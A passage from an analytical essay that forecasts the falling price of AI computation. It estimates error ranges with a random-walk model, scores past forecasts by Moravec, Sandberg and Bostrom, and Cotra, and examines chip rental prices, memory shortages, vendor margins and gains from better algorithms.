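Other measures show faster progress. Comparing the B300's 4-bit speed with the H200's 8-bit speed gives a nearly fivefold gain in speed per dollar. Epoch AI's short spending-weighted series grew by 49% a year, or about 40% without the extra credit for 4-bit speed. Both rates are above the top of the forecast range, 36%. The prediction about manufacturing has held up better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected density to improve much more slowly than Moore's law, and TSMC's plans to 2029 are consistent with that.

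On their figures, better designs will also improve price-performance about sevenfold in 15 years if designers keep getting 50% more operations out of each transistor per cycle every three years. A forecast with a tenfold time of 10 years requires a 32-fold improvement over the same period, so it assumes that other causes will supply a factor of about 4.5. Competition could do that by pushing chip prices closer to manufacturing costs, though only once. A tenfold time of 7 years requires a 140-fold improvement, so the other causes would have to supply a factor of 20, which would probably take much cheaper manufacturing as well.

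## Setting an error range and scoring past forecasts

A forecast needs an error range as well as a central tenfold time. The confidence interval on the past rate is far too narrow for this purpose. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years for the tenfold time of the MIPS trend. In the roadmap's formula for floating-point speed, those two rates imply that a dollar would buy between 1.1 and 2.3 billion FLOP/s in 2025. An H100 at $30,000 gives about 33 billion per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic.

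### Why forecast errors grow

A confidence interval on a fitted slope reflects only how well the data pin down the average past rate. Prices in future years will also depart from that average, and the departures can add up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a way to calculate the combined error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

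this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average yearly change + a random shock

If a shortage doubles the price of chips, an ordinary fitted trend line barely moves, and the forecast shows prices soon returning to it. In a random walk, by contrast, the doubled price becomes the new starting point, and later shocks add to it.

In the simplest case, the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K a year. A forecaster who estimates the average change from m past years and projects it t years ahead then has this error variance:

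error variance = K²(t + t²/m)

Each future year adds K² to the variance, which gives the K²t term. The rest comes from error in the estimated rate. Averaging m yearly changes leaves a variance of K²/m in the rate, and projecting the rate over t years multiplies its error by t and its variance by t², which gives K²t²/m. This second term is larger than the first when t is greater than m, meaning the forecast covers more years than the data.

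With K = 0.1 orders of magnitude, a horizon of 10 years and 15 years of past data, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/15), or 0.167. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.41 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. Uncertainty in the rate alone would give only 0.26 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.8.

Shocks to technology costs are correlated, though, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A correlation of about 0.45 between one year's shock and the next best matches Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, and including it raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.41 to 0.55. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, in orders of magnitude.

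| Years ahead | Uncertain rate only | With independent shocks | With correlated shocks | Last column as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 8.4 |

A K of 0.1 is realistic for computing. Farmer and Lafond's estimates, converted from natural logarithms, are 0.10 for transistors, 0.14 for hard drives and 0.17 for memory chips. They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. For a technology that improves tenfold every 7 years, their two fitted relationships give K values of 0.10 and 0.12.

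With a central tenfold time of 7 years, price-performance would rise about 140-fold in 15 years. The correlated-shock calculation puts an 80% forecast interval around that of roughly 14-fold to 1,400-fold. The same range, expressed as average rates, runs from tenfold every 13 years to tenfold every 4.8 years. A 95% interval would stretch from 27 years to 4. (Both intervals allow for K being an estimate from only 15 yearly changes, which makes extreme errors more likely than in a normal distribution.)

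The price-performance of AI chips moves in steps, such as the jump when Blackwell chips took over. Part of this unevenness comes from the timing of chip generations, and a late launch doesn't make prices permanently higher. Estimating K from these jumps would therefore exaggerate the error over a decade.

An error in the first or last price can also distort a forecast made with Farmer and Lafond's method, which estimates the average change from those two prices alone and starts the forecast from the last one. If the last of 15 years' prices were three times too high, a 10-year forecast would be about six times too high, because both its starting level and its rate of change would be wrong. A line fitted to all the machines is less sensitive to one bad price. Because the computing record is patchy, it makes sense to take the central rate from a fitted line and the width of the error range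 from the random walk.

Over a century, the choice of curve affects the error range more than future shocks do. With 60 years of data and the same K, the random-walk formula gives a 90% interval of nearly 7 orders of magnitude for a forecast 86 years ahead. Sandberg's forecast for 2100 has an interval of 37 orders of magnitude. He got it by refitting his S-shaped curve to random resamples of the historical machines, so it reflects uncertainty about the curve but not future shocks. He conceded that long-range forecasts should have "growing uncertainty in Moore's law".

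### Testing the method on other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from each past year using only the data available by then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of prices, looking up to 20 years ahead.

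Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, so the formula needs to allow for correlated shocks. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit. When they estimated it directly from the price records, they got a much lower value, which the tests rejected. They accept that using a single value for every technology is probably wrong.

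Their forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested in detail. This counts against extrapolating from a short spell of fast progress, although fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test a longer window. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly faster cost declines than occurred, but the evidence for this is weaker because few records are long enough to test such forecasts.

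The test makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, and dropped 13 that were not, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which trends would fail. The results do include errors from some abrupt changes of trend among the remaining technologies. But 39 of those 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and only four are hardware.

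Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules in 2013, using nearly the same data. The main rival to a steady yearly decline is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to Farmer and Lafond, the two rules roughly tied for first place. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the main result on errors as a growth rate of 2.5% a year. That rate is for the square root of the error in the logarithm, and does not mean that price forecasts go wrong by only 2.5% a year.

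*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later comparison, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, both rules missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. This is expected if production grows at a steady rate, because cumulative production then closely tracks time. Agreement between the two rules is therefore weak evidence that either forecast is right. Their forecasts for AI chips would differ if production sped up or slowed down sharply, but using Wright's law would then also require a forecast of production.

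### Moravec's affordable human-level hardware

Hindcasts apply one rule consistently, but people making real forecasts also have to choose a starting price and decide what counts as computing speed, and they can get either wrong.

In 1998, Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS. He reasoned that a 1,000-MIPS computer could do the work of the retina and that the brain is about 100,000 times as large. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030 and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

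The newest machine in his data, from 1997, offered 119 MIPS per $1,000. He said computer capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from the 1997 machine, those rates would reach the target in about 2036, 2027 and 2017, respectively. The 18-month rate, a tenfold increase every 5 years, fits his forecast best and implies about 80 million MIPS per $1,000 in 2026.

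In an early check of Moravec's forecast, Grace (2015) read a price of about $1 per billion FLOP/s off the extended line in his graph and estimated the actual price at $3. This threefold error after 18 years is smaller than the typical error from the random-walk formula, with or without correlated shocks.

The score for today depends almost entirely on which hardware counts. Grace converts a million FLOP/s to about 2.3 MIPS. At that rate, the $270 AMD graphics card from 2023 delivers 49 million MIPS, so two of them, costing $540 plus the rest of the computer, come within 2% of Moravec's target. Ordinary processors are far behind. Muehlhauser and Rieber's series stood at about 630,000 MIPS per $1,000 in 2014. If it then grew tenfold every 20 years, the fastest rate Coyle and Hampton found for 2015 to 2022, it would have reached only about 2.5 million by today.

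Moravec met this ambiguity himself when he rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 MIPS for general work. Graphics cards are less specialised than Deep Blue, but they reach their peak speed only on highly parallel work. They also have far too little memory. Moravec assumed that a brain-equivalent computer would need a megabyte for each MIPS, or 100 terabytes in all, and no $1,000 computer has that much.

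His dates also changed less than they should have when his assumptions changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier forecast that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. The 1998 target needed ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computation per dollar, yet the date hardly changed. If computation per dollar grows tenfold every 5 years, the date should have been a decade later, unless progress had sped up in the meantime. The AMD card gives about 80 times as many operations per dollar as the earlier target required.

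### Sandberg and Bostrom's two forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom made one forecast for ordinary computers and another for supercomputers. The forecast for ordinary computers started from 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007 and assumed tenfold growth every 6.4 years, which implies 1.6 billion in 2025. The H100 provides about 2.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, close to the forecast, and 33 billion at 16 bits. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would raise both H100 figures by roughly half.

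The forecast matches closely at 32 bits because two errors cancelled out. It started far too low for the hardware that AI would come to use, and then rose too fast. In a footnote, the roadmap mentions a debate over whether consumer GPUs already cost about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s. That would have been 5 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about 2,000 times the forecast's starting level. Tenfold growth every 6.4 years from there would have led to more than 2 trillion per dollar by 2025. The 2023 AMD card offers 79 billion, which amounts to tenfold growth only every 12.5 years from that 2008 level.

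Their forecast for supercomputers started at 10 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 and grew tenfold every 3.7 years, to about 400 billion in 2025. Even at 16-bit precision, the H100 reaches only a twelfth of that. A fair comparison would show a larger gap, because the forecast was for LINPACK, which uses longer numbers and measures achieved speed instead of peak speed. The error is mainly in the growth rate, which came from supercomputers whose cost was rising along with their speed.

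The published dates contain a separate mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Their table has a $1 million supercomputer reaching that speed in 2019, but their price formula gives 2026. The table's dates for $1 million machines fit a starting point of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, which was the speed of Roadrunner, a supercomputer that cost about $100 million. Treating Roadrunner as a $1 million machine made all of these dates about seven years too early. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with H100s at 16-bit precision would still cost around $30 million.

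The forecast for ordinary computers erred in the other direction. It was that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2023, but a single $30,000 H100 comes within 1% of that speed at 16 bits.

Their error range did better than their central estimates. For ordinary computers in 2025, their range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the MIPS tenfold time gives 0.15 to 78 billion FLOP/s per dollar, which includes both the 32-bit and 16-bit figures for the H100. The narrow interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years just includes the 32-bit figure but misses the 16-bit figure by a factor of more than 14.

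### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. It used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, to estimate how much computation training would need, and then projected how much a developer could buy. The price part of the model has three inputs: 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, a price that halves every 2.5 years, and a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.

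These inputs imply 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2026. On MIT FutureTech's 2026 figures for an H100 rented at $1.50 an hour and run at 40% utilisation, a dollar buys 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.8. Part of the gap arises because Cotra assumed utilisation of about a third, and applying that figure to the H100 reduces the gap to a factor of 1.5.

That remaining gap could come from the rate or the starting level, and a single later price isn't enough to tell which. Extending Cotra's price path back from 2025 gives 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. If that level was right, price-performance has since grown tenfold every 6.7 years instead of every 8.3, which is well within the range of estimates for AI chips at 16 bits. If the rate was right, the 2020 level was 1.5 times too low. Either way, the error is small compared with the typical factor of 2.4 that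 the random-walk formula gives over six years with correlated shocks.

Nobody can score the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar yet, because at Cotra's rate price-performance would not reach it until about 2078. The figure is at least the right order of magnitude for a physical limit. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the cost of electricity alone would limit conventional chips to roughly 2 × 10²³ 4-bit operations per dollar, given the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues estimated.

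A larger weakness is that Cotra gave the required computation a probability distribution but projected the affordable computation as a single path. The effect of a price error on the forecast dates depends on how fast spending grows. In the model, spending initially doubles every two years, which together with falling prices raises affordable computation by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a typical 15-year price error of 0.74 orders of magnitude would move a date by less than three years. Once spending reaches its limit of 1% of GDP and grows only 3% a year, the same error would move it by five or six years. Better algorithms would reduce both shifts.

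An accurate price forecast also doesn't guarantee an accurate AI forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the Bio Anchors report's premises "impressively correct" but its conclusion twenty years too late. The price of computation is one of several inputs to an AI forecast, and predicting it well is evidence only about that input.

### How much a short record can show

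The table compares the forecasts. The observed values are in current dollars and use the price of the chip or card alone, except for Cotra's forecast, where they use the rental price.

| Forecast | Tenfold time assumed | Value implied | Value observed | Main cause of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 5 years | 80 million MIPS per $1,000 (2026) | about 2.5 million on ordinary processors (estimated); about 180 million on graphics cards | Definition |
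| Sandberg and Bostrom, ordinary computers | 6.4 years | 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar (2025) | 2.2 billion at 32 bits; 33 billion at 16 bits | Definition and starting level |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputers | 3.7 years | 400 billion FLOP/s per dollar (2025) | 33 billion at 16 bits | Rate |
| Cotra | 8.3 years | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar (2026) | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | Rate or starting level, and utilisation |

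Four results from three sets of forecasters are too few to estimate how often such forecasts succeed. The results are also connected, because Sandberg and Bostrom checked their trend against data that came partly from Moravec. The outcomes overlap even more than the inputs, since the H100 supplies the observed value in three of the four rows and the move from ordinary processors to GPUs affects every row. One unexpected change in hardware could make several forecasts look good or bad together.

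The record also gives little evidence about whether forecasters' error ranges are the right width. Sandberg and Bostrom's wide range contained the outcome, but one success is weak evidence, because even a range expected to succeed only half the time could easily have done the same. Five successes in a row would be fairly strong evidence against such a range, since it would produce them only about 3% of the time if the forecasts were independent. Forecasts of a single price history are not independent. Farmer and Lafond got around this by pooling dozens of technologies, but that meant relying mostly on chemicals to judge a method for computers.

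The record does show how large the different mistakes are. Moravec's result changes by a factor of about 70 depending on which hardware is counted, and the H100's changes by a factor of 15 depending on the number format. The worst error in a rate was in the supercomputer forecast, which was off by a factor of at least 12 over 17 years. None of the statistical intervals above allows for a change in definition, because each was calculated on the assumption that the forecaster and the scorer will measure the same thing.

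Forecasters can remove much of this ambiguity in advance. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from a forecasting tournament, which asked for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The question specified the dates and 2021 dollars, but not the number format or whether to use peak or achieved speed, so an H100 could count as either $0.45 or $0.03 per billion FLOP/s.

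## Getting from chip prices to the cost of AI computation

A forecaster can predict the price trend for AI chips correctly and still misjudge what developers will pay, because developers pay for completed computation and many of them rent the chips that do it. The rent covers much more than the chip, and it changes with supply and demand as well as with technology.

### The cost of a delivered operation

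For rented chips, the cost of a training run is

training cost = operations × hourly rent ÷ (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

This is how MIT FutureTech's training run on H100s comes to $105 million:

10²⁶ × $1.50 ÷ (3,600 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ $105 million

The chip trend affects only the peak speed and part of the rent. Utilisation matters just as much. If the program reached 30% of peak speed instead of 40%, the run would cost $140 million. The 40% applies only while the program is running, but a developer with a long contract also pays for idle hours. If the chips stand idle a fifth of the time, each operation costs a quarter more. Some developers do have chips they aren't using. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who see AI startups quietly trying to offload capacity.

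Over time, the rent has to cover what the owner spends:

hourly cost = (price of the chip and its share of the data centre ÷ hours of useful life) + electricity, staff and interest

Two industry figures give a rough idea of the first term. *Adding It Up*, an analysis of data-centre contracts by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the research firm SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips. Together these figures imply a cost of about $104,000 per chip. Epoch AI's price data imply that the GB300 itself costs roughly $43,000, or about 40% of that. The rest pays for servers, extra memory, networking, power equipment, cooling and buildings.

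Those other parts may not get cheaper at the same rate as the chip. If the chip's 40% of the cost falls tenfold every 7 years, and the other 60% falls only as fast as chips have become more energy-efficient, about tenfold every 9 years, then an operation would be about 63 times cheaper after 15 years. The chip trend alone would make it 139 times cheaper. The 9-year rate suits buildings and power equipment, whose size depends on how much electricity the chips draw. It is probably too fast for memory, which has recently become more expensive.

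The hourly cost also depends on how long the hardware stays useful. Spread over four years, $104,000 comes to about $3.00 an hour, and over seven years, $1.70. Investors disagree about which is realistic. The short seller Michael Burry has accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long. But SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028, six years after the chip's release.

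A chip's useful life also depends on how fast new chips improve. When a new chip halves the cost of an operation, the owner of an old one normally has to halve its rent to compete, so fast progress makes old chips obsolete sooner. If progress slowed, owners could keep their chips longer. Extending a chip's life from four years to seven would cut the hourly cost of the hardware by 43%, a one-time saving that would offset some of the slowdown.

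### Who collects the margin

Nvidia's gross margin for its 2025 fiscal year was about 75%, so it charged around four times what its products cost to make. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, prices would halve. If technical progress cuts the price of computation tenfold every 7 years, it would take about two years to produce the same drop.

Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offered 1.9 times. But Epoch AI values the Google and Amazon chips at cost, while its Nvidia prices include the margin. If Nvidia's company-wide margin applied to the GB300, the chip's performance per dollar would be four times as high at production cost, putting it ahead of the TPU. If the GB300 were also rated at its 8-bit speed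 instead of its 4-bit speed, the two chips would be almost level. Google's advantage may therefore come mostly from not paying Nvidia's margin.

A developer that rents TPUs also pays more than Google's cost, because the rent includes Google's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, which should eventually give analysts a market price to compare with Nvidia's.

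The companies that rent out Nvidia chips have their own margins, which depend heavily on how long the customer commits. Cape Fear Advisors compared several contracts by their yearly revenue per megawatt. The last column of the table converts these figures at 480 GB300s per megawatt. That column is only a rough guide, because the contracts don't all cover the same chips or count megawatts in the same way. CoreWeave, IREN, Nscale and Elon Musk's SpaceX all rent out AI computing.

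| Commitment | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Approximate rent per GB300-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by the bank HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |
| Construction cost spread over 5 years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.00–2.70 |

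A customer who commits for a few months can therefore pay four times as much per hour as one who commits for five years. At a tenfold time of 7 years, prices would take more than four years to fall by that much. The cheapest five-year contract roughly covers the cost of construction, so its price should follow hardware costs fairly closely, while the prices of short contracts follow demand. According to SemiAnalysis, AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, so the widely reported short-term rents overstate what they pay for most of their computation.

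### The same training run in 1946, 2012 and 2026

MIT FutureTech estimated the cost of the same 10²⁶ operations on two older machines, the ENIAC and Titan (the largest supercomputer of 2012). For each, it added the costs of construction and lifetime electricity, then divided the total by the number of operations the machine could perform in its lifetime.

| Machine | Speed and utilisation | Costs included | Cost of the run, 2026 dollars |
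|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1946) | 500 FLOP/s at 100% | $487,000 to build; 9 years of electricity | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan (2012) | 27 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 25% | $97 million to build and upgrade; 7 years of electricity | $12 billion |
| H100 (2026) | 990 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 40% | Rent of $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

The cost falls by a factor of about 700 billion between the first two machines and 114 between the last two. MIT FutureTech gives the first figure as 719 trillion, but its own assumptions lead to almost exactly 719 billion, so the published figure is probably a thousand times too large.

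The slip affects MIT FutureTech's conclusion that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment in computing from 1946 to 2012. With the corrected figure, the ratio is less than 2. The two grew by similar factors, so the comparison doesn't show that efficient hardware contributed far more than investment.

Comparing the totals also exaggerates the slowdown, because the first period lasted 66 years and the second only 14. A tenfold improvement took an average of 5.6 years in the first period (66 ÷ log₁₀ of 719 billion) and 6.8 years in the second (14 ÷ log₁₀ of 114). On these numbers, progress after 2012 was a little slower but far from minimal.

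The first rate changes little under different assumptions. MIT FutureTech assumes that the ENIAC ran continuously at full speed for nine years, which is certainly too generous. At 25% utilisation, the run would have cost four times as much, but the time for costs to fall tenfold would only shorten from 5.6 to 5.3 years. The second rate is much more sensitive, as the next table shows.

| Change to the 2012–2026 comparison | Tenfold time |
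|---|---|
| None | 6.8 years |
| Count only a $30,000 H100 and its electricity, over 7 years | 5.7 years |
| Run Titan at 40% utilisation | 7.6 years |
| Rent the H100 at $2.74 an hour | 7.8 years |
| Use the H100's 64-bit speed | 16 years |

MIT FutureTech justifies Titan's 25% utilisation by citing answers from two AI models, Claude Opus and GPT 5.5, that the figure was reasonable. The comparison also mixes kinds of cost. Titan's figure covers an owner's spending on a whole machine and its power, while the H100's includes a rental company's other expenses and profit. The second row gives a lower bound that counts only the chip and its electricity.

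The number format makes the biggest difference. Titan's rated speed is for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, and the H100's is for 16-bit numbers. At 64 bits, the H100 peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s, and the run would cost about $1.6 billion. AI developers use the shorter numbers, so the 6.8-year figure fairly describes how their costs changed. But much of the gain came from a switch in format that cannot be repeated many times.

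Titan was also an expensive machine for AI arithmetic, even in 2012. The students who trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model behind much of the deep learning boom, used gaming graphics cards. Starting from those cards would lower the 2012 cost of the run and make the later fall in cost slower.

### Rents rise as hardware improves

Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. But rents started to rise in late 2025, although most observers had expected them to keep falling because newer Blackwell chips do the same work for less. The table shows how this changed the cost of the training run, with the chip and utilisation held constant.

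| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | $1.70 | $119 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 | $165 million |
| August 2026 | Ornn index | $2.69 | $189 million |
| September 2026 | Ornn index | $3.28 | $230 million |
| October 2026 | Transactions | $2.74 | $192 million |
| October 2026 | Advertised | $3.53 | $248 million |

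The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. The figures from Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing, appear in a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the last two, which differ by 29% in the same week. An analyst who compared the October 2025 contract price with the October 2026 advertised price would conclude that rent had doubled, but the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison gives a rise of about 60%.

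MIT FutureTech's price of $1.50 is lower than every price in the table, and using it can change whether a forecast looks accurate. At $1.50, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 projection for 2026 looked too pessimistic by a factor of 1.8, but at $2.74, a dollar buys 5.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, almost exactly the 5.3 × 10¹⁷ that Cotra's figures imply.

Renters in September 2026 also got little of a new chip's advantage. The B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as the H100, and performed about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations, so each operation cost only 9% less. In Epoch AI's purchase-price data for late 2025, the closely related GB200 offered 76% more performance per dollar than the H100, although that measure also includes some of the gain from shorter number formats.

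The H200 is another sign that price depends on more than peak speed. It does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but has more memory, and it rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more.

### The memory shortage

AI data centres need two main kinds of memory chip: DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. According to SemiAnalysis, contract prices for two common types of DRAM were on course in the first quarter of 2026 to reach four and five times their year-earlier levels. Server makers raised their prices by more than the parts' extra cost. Some data-centre operators then delayed or abandoned projects, and the lost supply pushed rents up further.

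The forecasting firm IDC now estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity (reported in Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). In its December 2026 forecast, IDC expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027 and to ease only in the second half of 2028.

The market researcher TrendForce expects DRAM prices to stop rising sooner. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports its quarterly forecasts, which add up to an increase of 8% to 31% over 2027. In TrendForce's main scenario, prices flatten in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In its pessimistic scenario for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper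 a year before RAM does* (2026) explains that NAND could become cheaper as early as the first quarter of 2027.

Memory already costs enough to affect the price of a chip. TrendForce expects HBM4, the fast stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in new AI chips, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the memory for a chip with 288 gigabytes would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. The difference between those figures is more than ten times the cost of making all the transistors in an H100.

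### Is scarcity only a passing deviation?

By late November 2026, the rental market was cooling. Parekh (2026) collects the evidence in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from around $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to others at 23% below the market rate. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

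An optimist about the trend would expect high rents to fall, because they encourage companies to build more capacity. JPMorgan estimated in June that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. After a similar shortage in 2023 and 2024, competition among rental companies had brought prices down by 2025.

But forecasts of when a shortage will end have a mixed record so far. In 2025, the consensus was that H100 rental prices would drop. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis concluded that they were more likely to keep rising, which was right for several months. As late as July, TrendForce expected memory prices to climb throughout 2027, but by November it had revised that forecast. Other industry sources think the memory shortage could last until 2029 or 2030.

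A more fundamental reason for distrust is that when chips are scarce, the rent depends on what the computation is worth to the buyer. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents could rise a long way before customers stopped paying. Cheaper manufacturing would then increase suppliers' profits without saving developers money.

This could keep prices high for years, but it can't cancel a long-run hardware trend by itself. If hardware costs fell tenfold every 7 years, sellers who wanted to hold the price of an operation constant would have to charge 139 times their costs after 15 years. Competitors and buyers would then have an enormous incentive to make their own chips, as Google and Amazon already do. A memory shortage could raise prices for longer if memory remained expensive to produce, but TrendForce's forecast of falling prices suggests that the main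 problem is a lack of production capacity.

How much scarcity matters therefore depends on the forecast horizon. If prices fall tenfold every 7 years, computation becomes 1.9 times cheaper in two years, so a doubling of rents can cancel that gain. For a two-year budget, the rental market matters at least as much as the chip trend. Over 15 years, the same doubling would delay a given price by about two years, well within the error range of any sensible forecast.

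The starting price still matters, because a random-walk forecast that starts from a shortage price would overestimate prices in every later year. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the H100's rent rose about 60%, whereas a tenfold price fall every 7 years would have cut the price of an operation by 28%. The gap is 0.35 orders of magnitude, more than three times the typical yearly shock of 0.1 in the random-walk calculation for computing hardware. Construction costs or five-year contract prices are a safer base for a long forecast, with a separate allowance for scarcity at the target date.

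### Spending and the price of a capability

People often use "the cost of AI" for three different things. The price of hardware is what a given amount of computing speed costs. Spending also depends on how much computation developers buy, and the price of a capability on how much computation it takes:

spending = price per operation × operations bought

price of a capability = price per operation × operations it requires

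Spending can rise quickly while hardware gets cheaper, because developers buy more of it. Spending can also rise without buying much more computation. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that capital spending by the big cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory's share rising from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027. Reading the 50% as growth in computing capacity would therefore have been badly misleading, although TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for 2027 memory revenue.

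The cost of a training run also differs greatly from the spending needed to carry it out. A developer needs about 29,000 H100s to finish the $105 million run in 100 days. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost nearly $900 million, not including servers or buildings, although the developer could use the chips for other work afterwards. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and answering users' requests, none of which is included in the $105 million.

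The price of a capability can fall even while hardware rents rise, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Between late August and late November 2026, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's prices per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) fell 49%, according to Parekh. If Anthropic's computing costs had followed those rents, each chip would have needed to process about 2.9 times as many tokens an hour to keep the same profit margin. More efficient models, long contracts that protect Anthropic from current rents, or a decision to accept thinner margins could each explain part of the gap between rents and token prices. Token prices are also an imperfect measure of what a capability costs, because a token from one model isn't worth the same as a token from another.

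Better algorithms can easily reduce costs faster than cheaper hardware does. If they halve a task's computation every year and the price of an operation falls tenfold every 7 years, the task's cost falls tenfold every 2.3 years. A forecaster who used 2.3 years as the hardware rate and then added an allowance for better algorithms would count the algorithmic progress twice.
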